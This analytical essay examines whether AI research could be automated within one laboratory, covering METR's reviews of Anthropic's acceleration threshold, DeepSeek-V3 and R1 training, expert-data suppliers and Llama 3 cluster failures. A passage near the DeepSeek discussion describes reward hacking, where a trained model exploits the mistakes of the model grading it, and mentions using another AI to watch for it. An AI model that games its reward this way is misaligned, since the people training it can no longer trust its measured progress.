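In May 2026, METR published a critical review of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Part of the problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that weren't detailed enough. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. (The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to Mythos Preview.)

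A company with no AI-led work, and so a share of zero at AL4, could in principle double its research speed if Claude's assistance halved the time each task took and nothing else held the research up.

Anthropic's current safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company newsletter analysis of Anthropic's filings. People can still be working at every step when that happens. The threshold mostly avoids the problem of choosing a denominator, because it doesn't depend on how much of the work counts as AI research. Applying it still requires deciding how to measure improvement and how much of it to credit to AI.

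METR's November investigation credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic. In the conclusions that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that the speed-up was about twofold but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which leaves out much of what makes research hard. People were still doing the research, with AI speeding it up as an assistant, which is the possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May.

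To meet the threshold, AI itself must double the pace of progress; speedups from other causes don't count. If models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounted for two-thirds of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi also quotes, nevertheless thinks Anthropic appears to have met the threshold already.

Anthropic gave its own answer within a week, when it amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing on November 10 to announce that it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Its determination is therefore partly a forecast. The day before the amendment, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner finds the two statements compatible, since the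 report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

Anthropic had earlier estimated that a doubling would require a gain in staff productivity "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it had observed, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Staff had put the observed gain at about fourfold, which implies about 40-fold for a doubling. The essay's own guess was that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. By November, according to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. People tend to overestimate such gains, so the real figure is probably lower. If AI caused most of a near-doubling while making staff at most 12 times as productive, the 40-fold estimate was much too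 high.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that omitting them makes METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious if acceleration is the danger. Still, Anthropic's own reporting has a mixed record here. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how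 much progress was speeding up.

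## One laboratory or the whole field

The claim that AI research is automated can refer to one laboratory or to the whole field, and it may be true of one laboratory long before it is true of the field. Anthropic and OpenAI measure the work of their own staff and AI agents. But every company also builds its models on outside research. Its researchers read other people's papers, borrow methods from published models, and run experiments on software that outsiders wrote. If AI systems took over everything those researchers do, the company could fairly say that its AI research was fully automated, even though people at universities and other companies were still supplying ideas for its next model.

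### What DeepSeek added to DeepSeek-V3

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a secretive company borrows from the rest of the field. The Chinese company DeepSeek is more open, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one language model in enough detail to trace where its main parts came from. Newer models have long since surpassed DeepSeek-V3, but it is still a good example.

DeepSeek-V3's basic network is a transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. To generate each token, a transformer uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's own method, multi-head latent attention, compresses these keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas a network of the same dimensions with ordinary attention would store 32,768.

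Most of the layers are mixture-of-experts layers. Each contains many small networks, or "experts", but uses only a few of them for any one token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time. Researchers elsewhere had built such layers by 2017 and had already run into their main problem, which is that a few experts may get most of the tokens while the rest go unused. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering the score when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when the expert gets too few.

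DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Low-precision training was an old idea too, but one very large number can force the computer to rescale everything around it, which makes small numbers less accurate. DeepSeek rescales in small groups, some with only 128 numbers, so an outlier reduces accuracy only in its own group. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

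| Part | Taken from outside | Added by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Transformer | Compressed keys and values |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | The layers themselves, and the penalty for imbalance | Smaller experts, some shared by all tokens; balancing by corrected scores |
| Position encoding | RoPE, which marks where each token stands; YaRN, which extends it to longer texts | A separate part of each key to carry the position |
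| Training target | Predicting several tokens ahead | Making the extra predictions in sequence |
| Low-precision training | 8-bit and 16-bit methods | Rescaling in small groups |
| Training software | PyTorch; the AdamW rule for updating parameters; ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing stored data among chips | The HAI-LLM framework; DualPipe, which lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time |

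The technical report describes HAI-LLM, DeepSeek's training framework, as the work of the company's engineers "from the ground up". But DeepSeek later explained that the framework relies on PyTorch, an open library for building neural networks, and that it built its software for running finished models on vLLM, another open project. According to Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech*, vLLM came from the University of California, Berkeley.

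DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the company's earlier research and experiments, as well as whatever others spent inventing the transformer, which DeepSeek used for free.

But DeepSeek already has the transformer, so an automated DeepSeek wouldn't need people to invent it again. A claim about how fast the next model will arrive depends on how many of that model's new advances come from outside the laboratory. Counting the table's rows can't give that number, because the rows differ too much in importance.

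### Which ideas did most of the work

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to weigh such ideas against each other. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, added some estimates from the literature, and extrapolated to the computing power of 2023. This accounted for a 3,360-fold gain, which they divide as follows:

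- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues trace these gains to ideas and don't assign them to institutions, but the transformer (2017) and the better balance (2022) both predate DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. By this account, DeepSeek inherited nearly all of the measured progress since 2012, as did most other laboratories.

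The extrapolation is from models with at most 29 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 23,000 times as many. The 352-fold figure depends on how much faster transformers improve with scale than LSTMs do, but the first two items still make up most of the gain if that difference is 25% larger or smaller.

A bigger difficulty in using these numbers to predict the future is that the answer depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. The transformer's huge share of past progress therefore doesn't imply that a laboratory that already uses transformers will get most of its next gains from outside.

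If progress keeps depending on rare changes of design, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, an isolated laboratory could refine its transformers for a while but would eventually need its own AI systems to devise a replacement. Those systems would also need plenty of computing power to recognise a good one, because a design that greatly improves large models may show little benefit in small ones.

### Is an AI project like a country or a species?

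In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could improve itself mostly through its own ideas or would always depend on many other projects.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks why the leading country isn't far ahead of the rest and pulling away, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answers that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already learned. Early humans, however, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because useful human genes never reached the chimpanzees.

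Yudkowsky then describes two extremes. At the local extreme, AI designs differ so much that projects can't use each other's improvements. There are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and one of them finds an improvement that lets its AI keep improving itself. A seven-day lead then grows into a wide technological gap.

In the global extreme, which draws on Hanson's arguments, successful techniques drive out the variety of designs. AI systems become similar enough to trade improvements, and an inventor gains more by selling an innovation than by hoarding it, just as a novelist sells a book to thousands of readers and buys other people's books with the money. Each system owes most of its progress to all the others, so none can race ahead alone. (This is Yudkowsky's version of the case. He admits that Hanson hadn't confirmed a related summary of his views.)

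Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected enormous returns on self-improvement. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. A lesser reason was that AI designs were so diverse and incompatible. But chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and this and Hanson's argument persuaded him that the global picture was "not completely unthinkable".

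Yudkowsky's lesser reason has held up poorly. DeepSeek-V3 consists largely of components developed by others, with DeepSeek's improvements added, much as one would expect from Hanson's argument. Other conditions have shifted in favor of Yudkowsky's view. Only a few companies lead, and Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's report partly because it could have shown rivals how to go faster. His main reason remains unsettled, since estimates of r, the returns to research effort, still fall on both sides of 1.

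### How far behind the followers are

Secrecy matters less if rivals soon catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The average is six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

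The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

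These are lags in capability, and ideas may spread faster or slower. A follower can catch up by reading the leader's papers, making the same discoveries independently, or buying more chips. A four-month lag is therefore compatible with followers mostly copying, in which case the leader is supplying much of the field's progress, or mostly rediscovering, in which case several laboratories could each manage fairly well alone.

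A short lag also doesn't guarantee a small lead. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and its rivals somehow stayed four months behind, those four months would contain more than three years of progress at the old speed. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead is a more extreme version of this scenario.

### What a tenfold speed-up is worth

Imagine a laboratory that produces 20% of the new advances it uses and takes the other 80% from outside. (Both numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them.) AI then makes its own research ten times as fast. If inside and outside contributions simply add, its total rate of progress becomes

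0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the old one.

So the laboratory can report a tenfold acceleration of its research, and be right, while its models improve less than three times as fast.

The gain is smaller if inside and outside work are complements. For example, each advance might need an outside idea that the laboratory then has to adapt, with the outside part taking 80% of the time. If the laboratory does its part ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.8 + 0.2/10), or about 1.2. Even infinitely fast work inside the laboratory would give only 1.25. A Cobb-Douglas function with the same shares gives an intermediate speedup of 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

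The gain is larger if the laboratory's AI can do the outsiders' work as well:

| How inside and outside work combine | Total rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Every advance needs both, in fixed proportions | 1 |
| Every advance needs both, one after the other | 1.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.6 |
| Contributions add | 2.8 |
| AI also replaces half the outside work, at ten times the speed | 6.4 |
| AI replaces all the outside work, at ten times the speed | 10 |

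The laboratory would have to do much more in the last two rows than in the others. To reach a total of 10 without outside help, it would have to produce 50 times its earlier output of 0.2. It would also need enough chips to run the kinds of experiments that the rest of the field used to run.

There is some evidence that inside and outside ideas can be complements, and some that they can overlap. DeepSeek's balancing method is useless without mixture-of-experts layers, so in that case they are complements. But when Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, small models became 7.9 times as efficient, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. If a laboratory's own improvements overlap like this with other people's, losing access to the others would reduce its efficiency by less than their separate gains suggest.

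Any given laboratory has a backlog of published ideas it has never tried, and faster researchers could work through it without waiting for anyone else. The gain might therefore start at 2.8 or above and shrink as the backlog ran out.

Research outside the laboratory will also change. If the laboratory sells its AI and everyone else's research doubles in speed, the total in the additive case is 1.6 + 2, or 3.6. If other companies respond to the competition by publishing half as much, the total is 0.4 + 2, or 2.4.

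### Counting the researchers

Counting only one company's researchers can also make estimates of r too low or too high, because its staff can grow much faster or more slowly than the field as a whole. If software doubles in quality every year while the number of researchers in the field grows by 50%, r is log 2/log 1.5, or about 1.7, and a fully automated loop would accelerate. Someone who counted only the staff of a young company that tripled in size every year would get log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, and conclude that the loop would slow down. With an older company that grew by 20% a year, the estimate would be about 3.8.

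If the count instead included many people who build products with AI but contribute nothing to the research, and they made the total double every year, r would be exactly 1.

Even a correct estimate for the field doesn't apply directly to one laboratory. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are for subfields of AI research, but the automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe belongs to a single developer. Ho and Whitfill's equation can be used to show how this matters, although they don't use it this way. Let *s* be the laboratory's share of all the research effort behind its software. Suppose the laboratory's own effort grows in proportion to software quality, outside effort stays constant, and total effort is the sum of the two. Progress then accelerates only when *r* × *s* is above 1.

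With a share of 20%, r would have to exceed 5, well above the central estimates. After the tenfold speed-up, the laboratory supplies 2 of the 2.8 units of effort, or 71%, so r only has to exceed 1.4. If one company ran millions of AI researchers, its share would be close to 100% and the threshold close to 1, provided those researchers could do everything the outsiders had been doing and had the chips to test their ideas.

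## Human text and human feedback as training data

Even a laboratory that no longer needed outside researchers would depend on people who have never worked on AI. Its models learn from what those people have written, and companies also pay some of them to teach the models directly. Neither contribution counts as AI research and development if the term is defined narrowly.

People's work enters training data in three ways. Most of the data is text that somebody wrote for another purpose, such as a recipe, a court ruling or an argument on a forum. Companies also pay people to write sample answers for an AI to imitate, or to rate the answers it gives. And they pay experts to write tasks and rules for grading them, so the AI can practise without a person reading every attempt. With a good grading rule, a company can score as many attempts at a task as it has computing power for, whereas a sample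 answer provides only one example.

### How long the public text will last

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; figures updated in 2024) compares the stock of public human-written text with the amount that the largest language models use. The paper starts from Google's index, which it estimates at about 250 billion web pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, this gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that treats each of these numbers as uncertain gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

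Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training a model on the same text several times can be worth as much as having up to five times more text. These two effects roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would match the estimated stock of human text, 400 trillion tokens, in a little over four years, in 2028. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on computing power, has the same median and a range from 2026 to 2032. If companies train models on more text than is ideal for their size, which makes the finished models cheaper to run, they would use up the stock about a year earlier. Even a large error in the estimated stock would change the date only modestly, since ten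 times as much text would last less than three years longer at the same growth rate.

Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about a fifth of the effective stock, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still relied on this forecast when they wrote that internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using private messages and closed social networks could delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but considered this a grave violation of privacy. Companies have since begun to buy business records. According to Inc. Russia, which relays a Business Insider report, the data supplier Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion within a year on firms'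 internal data and resell it to AI developers. It pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the records of a mid-sized firm. One recruitment company handed over its Slack messages and customer data, among other records. The employees who wrote such messages are unlikely to be paid or to have a say in the sale.

People also write a smaller share of the text on the public web than they used to. DeepSeek found that some web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

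A laboratory that runs out of new text keeps what it has and can train every later model on it, though AI work doesn't add to that stock. The 2028 date for running out comes from the growth of training runs, which depends largely on more chips. By the usual rule, the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of training compute, so a company with a hundred times the compute wants ten times the text. With a fixed stock of chips, it wants no more text than before, unless better algorithms shift the balance towards data. A shortage of text is therefore a bigger problem for a broad feedback loop, in which chips accumulate, than for a narrow one.

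### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

A narrow loop still has to produce AI systems that know more than people have written down. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how far a model can get without human examples of reasoning. The researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

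For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each one and gave it a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. (There was also a reward for using the right format.) Training then used each answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore requires questions that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

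During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But the hard questions came largely from people. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 problems like those in programming contests, 8,000 software bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

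R1-Zero also started from a base model trained on human text. DeepSeek-V3's training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which is why the base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six. If it had solved none, there would have been no right answers to reinforce. R1-Zero's training therefore did without human demonstrations but still relied on human text and exam questions. Both already exist, and another laboratory could reuse the same questions until they became too easy for its models.

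Machines can write some of the harder questions. Part of DeepSeek's set of 15,000 logic problems was synthetic, including ciphers and arithmetic puzzles. Villalobos and colleagues cite two earlier systems that went further: AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained only on machine-made attempts to solve geometry problems. A program can check the answers to all these tasks. The evidence is mixed for ordinary prose, which can't be checked this way. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote about 100 billion words a day in 2024, which would soon add up to a huge training set, but models that train repeatedly on their own output can produce more uniform and less realistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

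This is fairly favorable to a narrow loop, because much AI research can be checked by running experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can change a training method, run it and see whether it speeds up their own progress.

### A growing trade in expert work

The market for human teaching has grown quickly, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero might have been expected to shrink it. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, finds professionals who write tasks for AI companies and judge their models' answers. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* gives its latest annualised revenue. The figures for Handshake are in ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*, those for Micro1 are in Inc. Russia, and those for Snorkel AI are in CNA's *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand for complex AI*. Most of these numbers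 come from the companies or from unnamed sources.

| Supplier | Annualised revenue in 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | $1 billion four months before |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | $550 million in January 2026 |
| Micro1 | $500 million | $100 million eight months before |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million | About $20 million a year before |

The four figures add up to nearly $4 billion a year, though they are from different months. The total leaves out two other big suppliers, Surge AI and Scale AI. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

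*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its expert contractors.

The number of people who do this work is harder to establish. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reported in February that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at up to $100 an hour. That is about $50 a day each, so most of them can't have been working close to full time. By the time of Mercor's latest fundraising talks, the total had risen to more than $4 million a day. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed a far larger workforce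 in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), writing of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Divided among five million people, $4 million a day would be 80 cents each, so the five million must mostly be people who have only signed up or worked occasionally.

The jobs range from financial analysis to teaching xAI's chatbot Grok about internet memes. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 people who do this work. They described it as often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining, though it can pay thousands of dollars a month.

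Rapid growth in spending doesn't prove that AI progress depends on these people. A company that spends billions on chips may buy expert data simply because it is cheap by comparison. Much of the data also teaches models to do legal, medical or financial work, which is valuable to customers but does little for a system whose job is to improve AI. The best evidence that progress does depend on them is that coding is one of Snorkel's biggest areas of demand. Programs can check code more easily than almost anything else, yet AI companies still pay people to help produce coding data, because somebody has to think of tasks worth checking.

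AI is taking over part of this work too. Experts at Snorkel devise scenarios, tasks and grading rules, while AI does much of the quality control. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects that for the foreseeable future all data useful to AI laboratories will involve some human input and also need automated methods. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is somewhat more credible because the company sells finished datasets, not hours of labour, and would profit from removing people wherever it could. Micro1 already produces some data, such as descriptions of videos, without any people.

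Suppliers are also building simulated workplaces to train AI. Mercor has bought Deeptune, whose team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise office work. Micro1 sometimes takes a firm's records as they stood on a certain date and sells them as a simulation, so that an AI can learn to work on projects already under way. Both approaches use people's past work to create tasks that an AI can attempt any number of times.

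Foody says the aim is to teach an agent a job once so that it can do the job a million times. If that is right, each job needs human teachers only for a while, and demand for them lasts as long as there are new jobs to teach. He counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone.

### Lawyers are expensive, biology is slow

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training gives an idea of how much human work an automatic check can save. It took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, and a program graded them all. As an illustration, if they had been legal opinions and a lawyer had needed ten minutes to grade each one, the grading would have taken about 890,000 hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost $89 million, roughly what Mercor now pays its contractors in three weeks. Two thousand lawyers working full time could do it in about eleven weeks.

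So a large AI company could afford, at least once, to pay experts to grade legal answers that can't be checked automatically. It would have to pay again whenever a new model needed fresh judgments. The bill would be much lower if the experts wrote grading rules for an AI to apply instead of grading each answer themselves.

Biology has a different problem, which is that experiments are slow. DeepSeek trained its model in about 650 rounds of 8,192 answers each, and each round used what the model had learned in the ones before. If every round had to wait a week for a laboratory experiment, the training would take 12.5 years, and hiring more technicians wouldn't shorten it. Companies wouldn't train a model this way. They would probably use past experiments to build a second model that predicts the results of new ones, and train against its predictions.

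Guo and colleagues found that when one model gives the rewards for training another, the second may learn to exploit the first's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. This behavior, called reward hacking, becomes more likely as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable reward, they used examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

Better software could reduce the need for feedback. People learn law from far fewer than five million graded answers, and an AI that learned as efficiently would need fewer lawyers and fewer experiments. A narrow loop could get around the shortage this way, but only once such software exists.

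Expert judgment is otherwise close to a fixed input over a year or two. AI companies can and do use their revenue to hire more doctors, but their AI systems don't increase the supply of trained doctors. Chan and colleagues add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI systems that are better than they are. They also think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general. An intelligence explosion in a narrow loop might well leave AI far ahead of people in code and mathematics but much less far ahead in medicine.

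### Are human preferences part of the research?

Some human feedback concerns what people like, and there may be no correct answer to check it against. Giving such feedback arguably isn't research. A car factory can be fully automated even though customers choose the colour, and similarly, people who give this feedback would be choosing what an automated laboratory makes without helping to make it.

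DeepSeek's later work gives this view some support. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a more presentable model, DeepSeek-R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model imitated them to produce more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek gives mainly product-related reasons for doing this. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made its performance slightly worse but its answers easier to read. Here are four of the scores before and after all the extra training:

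| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.7 | 83.3 |
| How often a judge prefers its answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The model became much more pleasant to use but hardly better at mathematics or science. An AI system that only has to improve other AI systems could presumably mix two languages in its reasoning without harm.

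The third row of the table is the main reason to count preferences as an input. R1-Zero followed fewer than half of the instructions in that test, which would make it a poor research assistant, even for another AI. Most of the gain came in the first stage, after training on only a few thousand conversational examples. Safety is another reason. DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and few people would call that difference a matter of style.

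The work of rating answers can be separated from the authority to decide what counts as good. DeepSeek automated much of the rating. To train its model of helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the judgments clearly favoured one answer. AI systems can produce as much of this kind of feedback as a company has computing power for.

Preference rewards are based on a guess about what people want. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A laboratory could have a second AI watch for reward hacking, and perhaps a third check the second, but if the aim is to please people, somebody has to ask them at some point what they want.

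## Running and repairing a training cluster

A large training run links thousands of chips that calculate in step, so one broken chip can stop all of them. An AI system could do some of the work of keeping a run going remotely, through a computer, but somebody has to be in the building to pull out a dead server.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually full account of such a run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on a cluster of up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which Nvidia has since replaced with newer ones. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta's staff or its maintenance software had planned 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected, which is nearly eight a day.

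| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 |
| High-bandwidth memory attached to the chip | 72 |
| Bugs and other software trouble | 56 |
| Other chip faults | 48 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
| Everything else | 28 |

Meta puts about 78% of them down to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. (It prints 30.1% as the share for faulty chips, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%, and the counts do add up to 419.)

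Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training. People had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the other problems. For comparison, *ReviveMoE* (2026) relays that failures took up 56% of the training time of OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model.

The three interventions are the times when automation couldn't restart the run without a lot of human help, not the total number of repairs. When automation swaps a faulty server for a spare, training continues, but somebody still has to repair or discard the faulty server.

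### Repairs from a distance

The remote part of the work is mostly a routine. Software watches the cluster for errors, takes the suspect server out of service, brings in a spare, and restarts training from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model). Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this routine on a cluster the company helped run between August and December 2025. The cluster had 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 63 servers of eight chips each, with 60 servers for training and three as spares.

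Nvidia's chips report faults as numbered codes, and Lablup lists seven codes along with Nvidia's recommended response to each. A memory error that the chip has contained requires only restarting the program. A fault in the links between chips requires resetting a chip, and a chip that has vanished from its server's internal connections requires rebooting the server. Software can do all of this remotely, but the fault may return.

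Lablup's software restarted failed jobs without waiting for a person, trying again about every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 sequences of retries, and four of the sequences succeeded. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time. Median downtime was 3.3 hours with manual recovery and 1.9 hours with the software. Twelve sequences is a very small sample, and people may have handled the harder cases, but software is clearly good at retrying persistently.

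Restarting everything after each fault works less well as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its training time on a job with about 32,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to ten minutes, so useful training would fill only 44% of the time. They instead divide the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each training a copy of the same model on different data. When a chip fails, only its group stops, then fetches the current model from the other groups and rejoins. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%, though it doesn't speed up chip repairs.

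Finding the fault can be much harder than restarting the job. A few faulty chips return wrong numbers without reporting any error. In the 32,000-chip job, these errors and related numerical failures caused 37 interruptions. Meta's engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, the visible symptom was that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly become enormous.

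This work takes skill but no physical labor, and AI systems have started to do some of it. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, where it would normally take two to three days.

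A person still had to point Claude at the problem, and a company will naturally choose a good example. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on tasks this open-ended at 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. This problem was also one that a software change could fix, because its cause was a software setting. If the cause had been seven bad servers, Claude might have found them just as quickly, but the fix would have been to stop using them.

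Diagnosis may also require data that no single company holds. Five organisations shared the monitoring of Lablup's cluster, and they needed one another's measurements to explain a storage slowdown that had never appeared in tests on two to four servers. An AI system diagnosing the same slowdown would need permission to see all five sets of measurements.

### A cluster that nobody repairs

Suppose that AI systems do all the remote work, and nobody ever enters the building. How fast would the cluster shrink?

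The Llama 3 figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips would still work over time without replacements (this is an illustrative calculation, not Meta's). Faulty chips and faulty memory caused 148 + 72 = 220 interruptions among 16,384 chips in 54 days, a rate of 1.34%, or about 9.1% a year. If each fault destroys a chip and the rate stays constant, the share of chips left after *t* years is e^(−0.091*t*). About 91% of the chips would still work after one year, 83% after two and 64% after five.

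This overstates the loss of chips, because many faults clear after a reset or a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites two very different figures for the share of failures resolved by restarting on the same hardware. The share was 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-chip cluster. Both figures cover failures of every kind, so applying them to chips and memory alone is a guess. One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

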